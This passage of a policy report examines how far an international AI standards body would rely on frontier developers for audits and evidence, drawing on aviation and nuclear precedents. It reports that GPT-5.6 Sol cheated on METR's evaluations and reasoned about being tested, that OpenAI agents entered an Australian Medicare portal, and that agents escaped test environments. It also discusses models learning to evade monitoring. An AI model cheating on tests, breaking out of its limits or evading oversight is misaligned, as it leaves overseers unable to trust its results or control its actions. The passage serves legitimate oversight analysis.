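Smaller companies worry more about audits keeping them out of the market than about audits being too lenient. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to letting those companies decide who writes them.

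Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly answers this concern, since Cohere would probably not need to submit anything. But if banks and ministries started asking for a certificate, as airlines ask their partners for IOSA registration, a small developer might need one to do business with them even if the law didn't require it.

Criteria can also favour some products over others. Hassabis wants developers to work with the standards body on serious vulnerabilities that emerge after release. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can fix a problem for every user at once, while a developer that has published its model's weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded. The requirement is reasonable because those copies pose a real danger, but Google would find it much easier to meet than an open-weight competitor would.

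The Federal Trade Commission has a similar worry about the antitrust exemption that Amodei wants. Its head, Andrew Ferguson, warned that people could see such requests as "moat digging", according to Fladgate. Agreeing on a test for hacking ability is routine work for a standards organisation, but agreeing on when to release models or how fast to improve them is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. The planned authority might avoid antitrust trouble if it kept to testing, but then it couldn't coordinate the slowdown that Hassabis and Amodei think may be necessary.

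The policy scholars Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose investments they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They doubt that a board with an independent majority would solve this, because members' interests can shift over time. They add that developers currently grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, and that allied governments would hesitate to accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards.

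Developers reply that frontier testing needs scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and that industry has both. ETV Bharat mentions that some in the industry doubt CAISI has enough expertise or money to examine the newest models. Those doubts are fair, but funding is a political choice, and Britain already pays for a well-equipped institute. The argument about specialists is stronger, because few people outside the developers and a handful of institutes have tested frontier models.

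Nguyen and colleagues partly accept this reply. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools and lend staff to build them, but money from outside the industry would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. Developers would also commit money and access together for several years at a time, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either. The plan depends on that outside money, and governments have so far offered fairly little.

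### How an international body could inherit the criteria

Hassabis says his American body would provide "a strong starting point" for shared international standards. If the developers' own authority starts work in early 2027 and an international AI standards body begins drafting later that year, a standard that took as long as ICAO's would apply in late 2029 at the earliest. Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every three months, so the private tests could have been revised ten times by then. Auditors would know how to run them, and developers would have organised their work around them.

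The international body could name those tests in its own standard, as the NRC does with the pressure vessel code, or accept certificates from auditors the private authority has approved. The criteria might also reach the body through national law. California's panel wants the state to set its own standards while referring to national and international ones, so a test that began in a private working group could become part of state law and later part of the American negotiating position.

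If the standards body adopted criteria already used in private audits, it would start out knowing which tests flag harmless models and which are too easy to cheat. But it would also inherit any gaps in them. If the private tests covered only the 30 days before release, delegates might adjust the number of days and never add earlier tests.

Public alternatives exist. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with developers and others on practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute isn't trying to impose requirements, so developers will probably have a lot of say in the result, but a government team will at least be involved in the drafting. Australia went further in November, announcing plans for a regulator that could penalise frontier developers. Developers would have to allow independent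 evaluation of their models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a bill or said who would choose the evaluators.

### Should the body use private auditors but not private rules?

The four tests for a channel give different results for doing an audit and for writing its criteria. An international body with a small staff could not inspect every frontier developer several times a year, so it would lose a lot without private auditors. It would lose less by refusing to adopt the developers' criteria, because safety institutes, universities and the auditors could write good criteria, provided that developers told them which audit tests were impractical.

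Whether auditors would have a conflict of interest depends on who hires them. If developers hire them, auditors compete to be acceptable to the same few companies, and adding more auditors could increase the pressure to please those companies. Competing developers have more reason to find faults in each other's models. Elon Musk has proposed that they test one another's models before release, and Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercially available models. The agreement wouldn't cover unreleased models. Two companies that expect to keep testing each other might also become lenient, although each would gain a lot from exposing a serious flaw in the other's product.

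A slanted audit would be easiest to detect if the body repeated some of the work, as the inspectors did in Gujarat. National institutes could rerun a sample of the tests on released models and compare the results. Rerunning tests wouldn't check an auditor's judgement that a company had responded well to an incident, or that its staff took warnings seriously. The body would need the auditor's notes and the company's records for that, and a confidentiality agreement between the auditor and the company could prevent it from getting either.

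## Would the body depend on developers for its evidence?

An international AI standards body would need much more from developers than an auditor's confidential notes. It would need test results, details of training and reports of what went wrong inside the company, and developers would be the only source for much of this. Governments would partly decide how dependent the body became. ICAO gets most of its aircraft data from the companies that make the aircraft, while the IAEA's safeguards inspectors measure nuclear material themselves because states have agreed to let them.

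### What ICAO gets from industry

ICAO publishes databases on engine emissions, aircraft noise and aircraft CO2 emissions, but it doesn't take the measurements itself. Manufacturers measure their own products using ICAO's procedures, and the aviation authority of the state of design approves the results.

Manufacturers can then choose whether to let ICAO publish them. DGAC's *General Information on the NoisedB database* explains that the French aviation authority asks other authorities for new noise data, and they ask their manufacturers. ICAO says the engine figures are likewise "voluntarily provided by manufacturers". The FAA hosts ICAO's CO2 database but takes no responsibility for the contents.

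Measurements from outside the industry are rare. The list of changes in EASA's *ICAO Engine Emissions Databank* (2026) goes back to 1995 and mentions only one set of figures from a government's own research, which the Swiss aviation authority supplied for a single engine in 2020. The list also records many corrections, so somebody checks the data, but most corrections fix units, labels and misprints.

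| Evidence | Who supplies it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions and noise of existing aircraft | Manufacturers | The state of design's aviation authority |
| Improvements that future aircraft could make | Manufacturers | CAEP's working groups review it, but nobody can test it |
| Fuel prices and airlines' financing costs | Mainly IATA | CAEP's economists |
| Accidents | Governments | Government investigators |
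| Data from routine flights | Airlines | Airlines, and regulators in some countries |

Airlines' safety data reaches ICAO less directly. ICAO's standards require airlines to analyse flight data from their larger aircraft routinely, so that they notice problems such as repeated unstable landings before one ends in a crash. The detailed data normally stays with the airline. IATA pools some of it from many airlines and has had an agreement to exchange safety information with ICAO since 2010. ICAO therefore depends more on industry for information about near misses than for information about accidents, which comes mainly from governments.

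### How ICAO tightened its CO2 limit

On 27 March 2026, ICAO's Council adopted stricter noise and CO2 standards, including a 10% tighter CO2 limit for new aircraft designs (ICAO, *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards*). Governments ran the computer models behind this decision, but manufacturers supplied the most important figures.

ICAO's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) shows that the working groups of CAEP, ICAO's environmental committee, relied on manufacturers for most of their CO2 and noise data. The groups began with a list of 156 aeroplanes and needed a CO2 figure for each one still in production or about to enter production. This figure measures fuel burned per unit of distance, adjusted for cabin size. Manufacturers supplied 84% of the CO2 figures and 85% of the noise figures the groups needed. For 20 aeroplanes, the groups used CO2 estimates from a commercial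 program called Piano, but only after the manufacturers had approved their use.

The groups then agreed to count technology as technically feasible only if it would probably have passed flight tests by 2029. For each aeroplane and each possible limit, manufacturers told the groups whether they could improve the aeroplane enough to comply. They offered CO2 or noise improvements for 72 of the 156 aeroplanes. The largest CO2 improvement was 17.7%, and the average was 3.6%. No authority could certify these answers, because the improved aeroplanes didn't exist yet.

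The answers helped the groups decide which limits to study. The groups chose seven for new designs, from 3% to 17% tighter than the existing limit for large aeroplanes. They included the strictest mainly to test the edge of the range.

The answers also affected how much CO2 a strict limit appeared to save. In one of the two modelling approaches, the modellers assumed that if no aeroplane in a market segment could meet a limit, airlines would keep buying the existing ones. Owen (2025), in *Emissions Technical*, reports that under this approach the 9% and 17% options saved less CO2 than some weaker ones. A manufacturer that said an improvement was impossible could therefore make a strict limit appear to save less CO2 than a weaker one.

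The other approach made the 9% option look unusually good instead, because it replaced the missing aeroplanes with larger ones, which need fewer flights to carry the same passengers. Owen, who co-leads CAEP's emissions group, thinks reality probably lies between the two.

American and European modellers ran separate simulations of the future fleet for about half the scenarios and got similar results. Comparing the results was a good check on the calculations, but it couldn't have revealed a mistake in the manufacturers' answers, because both simulations used them.

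Industry had less control over the cost estimates. The modellers took the 2018 fuel price of $1.90 a gallon from IATA but raised it to $3.00 to allow for more expensive fuels in future. The higher price made fuel-saving aircraft look more worthwhile. They estimated crew and maintenance costs from figures that airlines must report to the US government.

CAEP finally recommended a limit 10% tighter for large aeroplanes and 3% tighter for small ones, halfway between two of the options it had modelled. Members had asked about intermediate levels, and manufacturers had supplied extra answers for 16 aeroplanes, but the modellers didn't rerun their analysis with those answers.

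The cut-off date probably limited the standard more than any single answer did. The limit applies from the end of 2031 for new designs and from 2035 for aircraft already in production, but for both the groups counted only technology ready by 2029. An improvement that manufacturers expected to finish in 2030 therefore didn't count as feasible for either.

None of this shows that manufacturers understated what they could do. The adopted limit is tighter than four of the seven options, and only the manufacturers knew which improvements were nearly ready. A limit that nobody could meet might also lead companies to put off designing new types, because existing types don't have to meet the limit for new designs.

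Outsiders have long suspected that the standards are too easy to meet. In February 2025 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, said that ICAO's previous CO2 standard was about a decade behind the best technology. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, had earlier complained in *ICAO decides CO2 standard* that CAEP's confidentiality rules "can work against good environmental outcomes". It is hard to judge whether manufacturers could have done more this time, because the published charts of their answers don't name the aeroplanes.

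Any error would also spread beyond ICAO, because the same analysis is attached to a European rule proposal as EASA's *Information on the ICAO regulatory impact assessment* (2026). Owen says CAEP is interested in using public datasets in future assessments, which would help with existing aircraft but could not show what a manufacturer is able to build next.

### Why safeguards inspectors bring their own instruments

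The IAEA has both kinds of evidence. It and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run a reporting system for accidents and faults at nuclear plants. An operator tells its national regulator about an event, and a national coordinator writes a report if they decide other countries could learn from it. In Britain, a government department appoints the coordinators, according to ONR, the country's nuclear regulator. The IAEA trains coordinators to write good reports, but it cannot order a plant to hand over its logs.

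Countries submitted 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system*. With about 450 reactors in operation, that is roughly one report a year for every five or six reactors. The reporting system is meant to share only events with wider lessons, so a low number isn't necessarily a bad sign. But the IAEA can't easily tell whether a country reports little because its plants are safe or because its coordinator is reluctant to report events.

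Safeguards inspectors don't have to rely as much on what they are told. A state declares how much nuclear material each facility holds. Inspectors then count the containers, choose some at random, weigh them, and measure the radiation they give off. They send small samples to the agency's own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, which can pick up traces of uranium or plutonium too small to see. Cameras keep recording between visits.

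Part of the difference is legal. A state with a safeguards agreement has to let inspectors in, while no treaty lets ICAO take an engine from Rolls-Royce and test it. Another part is the kind of question each body has to answer. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they couldn't measure what a manufacturer could build several years from now, which is what CAEP wants to know.

Inspectors with good instruments still need to know where to look. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the material Iraq had declared. The agency then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but states can choose whether to sign it.

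### What evidence would an AI standard need?

Komaitis warns that governments could come to depend on AI companies "for the evidence needed to regulate them". How serious this is depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What others can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | The developer, and any institute or evaluator it works with | A lot about released models, from their own tests |
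| Training details | The developer | Rough estimates of the computing power used |
| Internal incidents | The developer, and the victim if there is one | What happened on the victim's own computers |
| Near misses | The developer, if it noticed | Almost nothing |
| Use data | The developer, cloud companies and business customers | Their own part of the picture |

Usage data shows what people do with a model, including how often they try to misuse it. The standards body would need this data to know whether a safeguard works outside the laboratory. Nobody has complete usage data for an open-weight model, because anyone can run a copy without telling the developer.

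Near misses are the hardest to find out about. If an AI agent tries to leave its test environment and a filter stops it, nobody outside the company has any reason to know. A standards body would still want to hear about it, because the filter might fail next time.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluation results can be hard to interpret even when the developer cooperates. On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were meant to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

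The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or breaking a task's rules. METR detected this more often than with any other public model it had tested the same way, so the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
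| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a standard required extra safeguards above 50 hours, the model would need them under two of these methods but not under the first. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Each method is defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, and finding a way around the rules is itself a worrying ability. A standards body would have to choose a method before seeing any results, or developers would argue for whichever one suited their model.

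METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and would not enable fully automated AI research. It may well have been right, but because its own measurement had failed, it had to rely partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores from OpenAI.

OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access, including two versions of the model, the model's unedited reasoning, and information about internal incidents. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR had evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on similar terms.

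### How much AI research do the models do?

A standard might also require stronger safeguards once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, because progress could then become too fast for regulators to follow. Currently, figures on AI's share of that work come mainly from developers.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic had earlier said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. Both figures could be right, since writing code is only part of research, but a standard with a 50% threshold would apply if it used the code figure and not if it used the research figure.

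Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had produced the ratings behind the 26%. An outsider would need to see a sample of the projects to judge what "led" meant. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements that month when it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A developer might slant these numbers up to impress investors or down to stay under a regulatory threshold. The standards body could look for discrepancies between what a developer tells it and what the developer tells shareholders. It would learn more by choosing projects at random and having its own staff rate them.

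### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the incident.

Piper Alderman reports that the government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. A government review made 18 recommendations, including that ministers consider compulsory deadlines for reporting hacking by AI agents and other unintended behaviour. The government accepted them. Its 10 November plan for regulating frontier developers would require them to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", but it has not yet said how rapidly or what counts as an incident.

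A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would have shortened only the second delay. The first delay was longer, and such a deadline doesn't start until someone notices the incident. A standard would also have to require developers to monitor their agents well enough to notice incidents. Otherwise, a company with poor monitoring would have less to report than a careful one and might look safer.

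METR had a similar problem interpreting the incidents OpenAI had shared. It found them fairly reassuring, because they showed that OpenAI's monitoring was catching bad behaviour and that the company was willing to disclose it. But it said it might worry more if future models seemed to behave much better, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A standards body therefore couldn't assume that the company with the fewest incidents was the safest.

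Companies might report more if, as in aviation, a regulator couldn't use everything they disclosed against them. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended extending such protections, and the government has agreed to explore them. They would be particularly useful for near misses, which a company could otherwise keep to itself without much risk. But if the protections were too broad, a negligent company could report an incident mainly to avoid a penalty.

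Victims could supply some of the evidence too. Komaitis points to the Morris worm, a program that disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. Afterwards, organisations set up their own teams to respond to attacks, and in 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting those teams across borders. A standards body could collect reports from them and compare them with what developers had told it. Such reports would have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, but not with an agent that misbehaved only inside its developer's systems.

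### Which version did the body test?

An aircraft manufacturer can't legally have one design certified and sell another. The aviation authority checks that the test aircraft matches the design on paper, and every aircraft the manufacturer builds has to match it too.

A developer may have many versions of the same model. Some come from earlier in training, some have fewer safeguards, and some have more tools or more time to work on a problem. If the developer chooses which one the body tests, it could pick a fairly harmless one without falsifying any results. It might also submit the version it plans to sell while its own staff use a more capable one. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and what METR calls a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer restrictions, but no rule required OpenAI to do so.

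When the body tests a model, it could record a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. Inspectors with access to the company's servers could later use the fingerprint to check that customers were using the same model. They would need to check the filters, tools and instructions around the model separately, since changing those can make it more or less dangerous without altering the weights.

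Even if the body tested the right version of a model, the model might behave differently during the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model could learn to behave well in tests without its developer intending it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation. The body would therefore want to compare its test results with records of ordinary use, which the developer would normally hold.

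### Using developers' models to run the tests

Testing an AI agent can produce thousands of pages of records, more than a small staff can read. Evaluators increasingly use AI models to write test questions, simulate users and mark the answers. The best models for this work would often belong to the companies the standards body was supposed to check.

The closest precedent in nuclear power is equipment that IAEA inspectors sometimes share with a plant's operator. The agency can check whether anyone has tampered with the readings. A language model's judgement is much harder to check, and the model could have the same blind spots as the one it is marking. Models also sometimes rate their own answers more favourably than a person would.

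A developer would also have practical power over the tests. It could withdraw its model, or update it so that this year's scores were no longer comparable with last year's. It could also block requests that look dangerous, even when they come from someone investigating a real attack. A restriction of this kind led Hugging Face to use a Chinese model in July.

The body could avoid much of this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else could change it. But a weaker model might miss a clever form of cheating. For difficult cases, models from two rival developers could mark the same answers, and a person could settle any disagreement.

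It should also have people recheck some of the answers that both models passed. If 5% of those marks were wrong, rechecking 60 randomly chosen answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. That would take a few experts a few days, so this kind of dependence looks fairly easy to reduce.

### How much of the evidence could the body check?

Data is probably the most important of the five channels by the first of the four tests (what the body would lack without industry). A standards body could write a reasonable standard without a developer's observer or secondee, but without information from inside the companies it would know little about how models behave before release, when most of this year's known incidents happened.

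Others could supply some of this evidence. Cloud companies, for example, know roughly how much computing power a customer uses. But only the developer has its training records and knows about its near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators closer access, which would help, but the companies can narrow or end that access.

Rivalry between developers would help the body less with evidence than with arguments about a draft, because developers can't see one another's records. Victims have a stronger reason than rivals to contradict a developer, and they have evidence of their own.

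The body's ability to detect a slant would vary just as much. It could repeat a test on a released model, but it couldn't check a developer's claim that a safeguard will be ready in two years, just as CAEP couldn't check manufacturers' answers about future aircraft. It could at least keep such forecasts and compare them with what the developer later achieved.

To investigate incidents and near misses, the body would need a right to examine records that the developer hadn't selected. Governments can create such a right, and EU law already lets officials demand information from developers. But the right would be of little use if the developer had never recorded the event or had deleted the logs, so the standard would also have to specify which records developers must keep and for how long.

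## What has limited industry influence, and would it work for AI?

A right to examine records is one way to limit industry influence. Aviation and nuclear power have several others, each of which weakens different channels of influence.

| Limit | Channels it mainly weakens | How |
|---|---|---|
| Informed opponents in the meeting | Observer seats | Someone else can dispute the company's technical claims |
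| Seats reserved for regulators | Observer seats, company staff on delegations | Companies take no part in the final decision |
| Audits of states | National champions | Other countries learn which governments supervise their companies poorly |
| Assessed budgets and public laboratories | Seconded experts, data dependence | The body can hire its own staff and repeat tests |
| Conflict and publication rules | Seconded experts, observer seats | Outsiders can see who asked for a change |
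| Accident investigation and powers to demand information | Data dependence, private audits | Officials choose which records to examine |

### Pilots, manufacturers and the lithium battery ban

Pilots have a strong reason to contradict airlines about safety, because they are on board when something goes wrong. Their unions take part in ICAO's technical work through the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). Air traffic controllers have a similar federation.

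The best example of their influence is ICAO's 2016 ban on carrying lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. Fires had brought down two cargo aircraft carrying lithium batteries, in Dubai in 2010 and off South Korea in 2011, killing all four pilots. The FAA burned batteries in its own laboratory and found that they could give off explosive gases and that an aircraft's fire suppression system couldn't stop the fire spreading from one battery to the next.

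The pilots' federation IFALPA and the manufacturers' association ICCAIA asked for a ban. The airlines' association IATA and the battery industry opposed it, partly because they feared that shippers would hide batteries in other cargo. The Council sided with the pilots and manufacturers, although ICAO's own specialist panel had declined to recommend a ban.

The pilots probably couldn't have won this argument alone. They had test results from a public laboratory, and the manufacturers supported them against the airlines, who were the manufacturers' customers. The ban left out cargo aircraft, although both crashes involved them. ICAO instead limited batteries shipped on those aircraft to a 30% charge.

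Unions have their own interests too. They opposed IATA's attempt in 2025 to raise pilots' retirement age to 67, and younger pilots get promoted sooner when older ones retire. Unions also need information that companies may not give them. About a month after the Lion Air crash, American Airlines' pilots complained to Boeing that it had never told them about MCAS, the software involved. Their union pressed for quick action, but the 737 MAX kept flying until after the second crash.

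Airlines can put pressure on manufacturers as customers. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the heads of several US airlines asked to meet Boeing's directors without its chief executive. Days later, the chief executive announced that he would leave. Boeing had many other problems by then, but losing its customers' confidence probably weakened his position.

AI has nobody quite like these pilots. Developers' engineers know how the systems work, but many own shares in their employer, and no international federation represents them. The closest equivalents are business customers, who can't see inside closed models, and incident victims such as Hugging Face.

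An AI standards body could give observer seats to security teams, business customers and unions, and pay for them to attend. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that big technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Another thought that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. The funding would therefore have to last several years.

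### Do reserved seats keep industry out?

Only senior regulators sit on the IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards, which endorses the final text. The rules are looser for the five committees below it. Under the IAEA's terms of reference, each state nominates a "senior representative", who doesn't have to be a regulator, and members may bring experts. Members should also coordinate the views of stakeholders at home and present a national position. A company can therefore get its views to these committees through its own government.

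Reserving seats for regulators isn't enough if companies have too much influence over them, as Japan's experience before the Fukushima accident shows. The country's nuclear regulator, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In the early 1990s another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, asked utilities to help explain why plants didn't need to prepare for a long loss of electrical power. In 2011 a loss of power disabled the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi.

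IAEA reviewers who visited Japan in 2007 considered its nuclear regulator, NISA, effectively independent, although they suggested making this clearer in law. An inquiry set up by Japan's parliament later blamed the 2011 Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. Reserving a seat on an IAEA committee for such a regulator would have done little to keep out the utilities' views.

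AI could have the same problem, because the American testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business. Reserving seats for officials would still be worth doing, since it would keep company employees out of the final vote. The standards body should also ask whether those officials have legal powers over developers and whether their ministry is supposed to help the industry grow.

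### Auditing governments

Since 1999, ICAO has audited how well its member states supervise aviation. Its auditors ask several hundred questions about a state's laws, inspectors, training and enforcement, and ICAO publishes the scores. If the auditors find a serious danger that the state isn't correcting, ICAO warns the other members.

These warnings can be very effective. An audit in early 2015 found that Thailand had certified airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand separated its regulator from the department that ran airports and re-examined its international airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017.

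The audits make it harder for a government to protect its airlines through lax supervision. But they mostly check whether an authority has suitable rules and staff, and can't examine every decision it makes. The United States had scored well above the world average before the FAA certified the 737 MAX.

An AI standards body could audit governments without examining any models, by checking whether each government can demand a developer's records, stop a dangerous test and hire enough specialists. Most governments would probably do badly at first.

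It would be much harder to penalise governments that kept scoring badly. Thailand needed access to foreign airports more than other countries needed its airlines. With frontier AI, other countries usually depend more on the country being penalised, and few would give up American or Chinese models just because the US or Chinese government had scored badly.

### Who pays, and who owns the laboratory?

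Member states pay compulsory contributions to the regular budgets of ICAO and the IAEA. This protects both agencies from companies that might offer money for one project and withdraw it from another. The protection is only partial because both agencies have come to rely more on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff.

An AI body with compulsory contributions would still depend on developers' home governments. On the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22% and China 20%. If the AI body used the same scale and had a budget of $100 million, the two countries would owe $42 million. They couldn't choose which projects their contributions paid for, but either could pay late. Capping each member at 10% would reduce this risk, but the other members would have to pay $80 million instead of $58 million.

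Public laboratories also help limit industry influence, as the FAA's did by testing batteries. ICAO has no laboratory. The IAEA has several, which analyse samples from its inspectors and do research in areas such as food and medicine, but they don't test reactor designs. An AI body could set up its own laboratory fairly cheaply, but it would still need access to unreleased models.

### Declaring an interest is not enough

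Both agencies have conflict-of-interest rules for staff and secondees. An AI body could easily copy them and add a public register of experts' employers, shares and recent consulting work. But disclosing a conflict of interest can have an unwanted effect on the person who discloses it.

Declaring a financial interest would, on its own, be weak protection against industry influence. The researchers Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Experienced officials might do better than the participants did.

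Barring people with a conflict of interest from a decision is a stronger safeguard, and both agencies do this by keeping secondees out of policy decisions. An AI body could let a developer's engineer explain how a test works but not vote on the pass mark. The field is small, and many of the people who understand the newest models work for a developer or own shares in one, so the rule could keep much of the relevant expertise out of decisions.

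If the standards body published each request to change a draft, along with the evidence for it, a rival or a university could point out what the evidence left out. Few outsiders could do this for a claim about an unreleased model, so the body's own staff would also need to see the underlying results.

### After an accident

Aviation has a well-developed system for learning what a company got wrong. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can take part, as can the airline's home country. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Manufacturers' engineers usually help, but the investigators write the conclusions.

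Independent investigators can also continue an inquiry when a manufacturer prefers another explanation. Two Boeing 737s rolled suddenly and crashed in the United States in 1991 and 1994. Boeing suggested that a pilot's use of the rudder pedals could explain the second crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, concluded in 1999 that a valve had most likely jammed and moved the rudder the wrong way. The FAA later ordered airlines to fit a redesigned rudder control system.

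Annex 13 would be difficult to copy for AI because of where the evidence is. An aircraft carries its flight recorders, so they usually end up in the country that leads the investigation. If an AI agent escapes in California and attacks a company in France, most of the records that French investigators need will be with the developer in California.

### What the EU has learned with its new powers

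The European Union has started using legal powers of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The European Commission, which includes the office, can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

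The office normally begins by requesting information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't sufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Under the act's recitals, the office can have independent experts carry out the evaluation (European Union, 2024).

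The office sent its first requests in late August. It asked some providers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and missing summaries of their training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes all 30 as facing questions about safety, but Mondaq's more detailed account gives no number for the safety requests.

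OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged those documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The formal questions included whether the companies ran models in environments the models couldn't break out of.

All the companies replied, but the Commission still needed more information. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that on 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com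 IA* (2026), the Commission sometimes learned of others from the press, and Virkkunen thought that companies didn't always know what their own agents were doing.

The Commission has therefore got more answers through these powers than it did through voluntary cooperation, but it does not yet have a complete account. As of early December, it had shown no sign of having used Article 92 or fined anyone.

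#### Does the law cover models during testing?

The most important legal question is whether the AI Act applied to the summer's incidents. The act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption leaves the AI Office with no authority over the escapes. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of the law's limits.

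Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The exemption also doesn't cover real-world testing, so the Commission could argue that the exemption ended when an agent reached another company's servers. That argument might fail, because the developers hadn't planned a real-world test. An international standard could avoid the dispute by stating that it applies from the start of training.

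#### Getting access to the model

Access to models has been harder to get than answers. In May, before the powers applied, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, later that month. The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of access, and White House restrictions on foreign users complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September but didn't get the newer version 5.1, as Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New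 Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

ENISA got access through negotiation, so its case doesn't show what would happen if the AI Office demanded access to a model under Article 92. To prepare for that possibility, the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on companies' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also consult a scientific panel of 60 experts.

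Some member states want to go further. Finland and Estonia called in November for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that Hungary has proposed making developers accept independent evaluators inside their laboratories.

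An international body could have similar powers only if its members agreed to them and passed laws to enforce them. The EU can threaten to exclude a company from a market of about 450 million people, but an international body would have to persuade its members to make that threat. Even then, the threat wouldn't cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

### Would AI safety institutes be more independent?

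*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that AI safety institutes should do more standard-setting, because they have technical staff but belong to governments. It rates three ways of organising this.

| Arrangement | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise |
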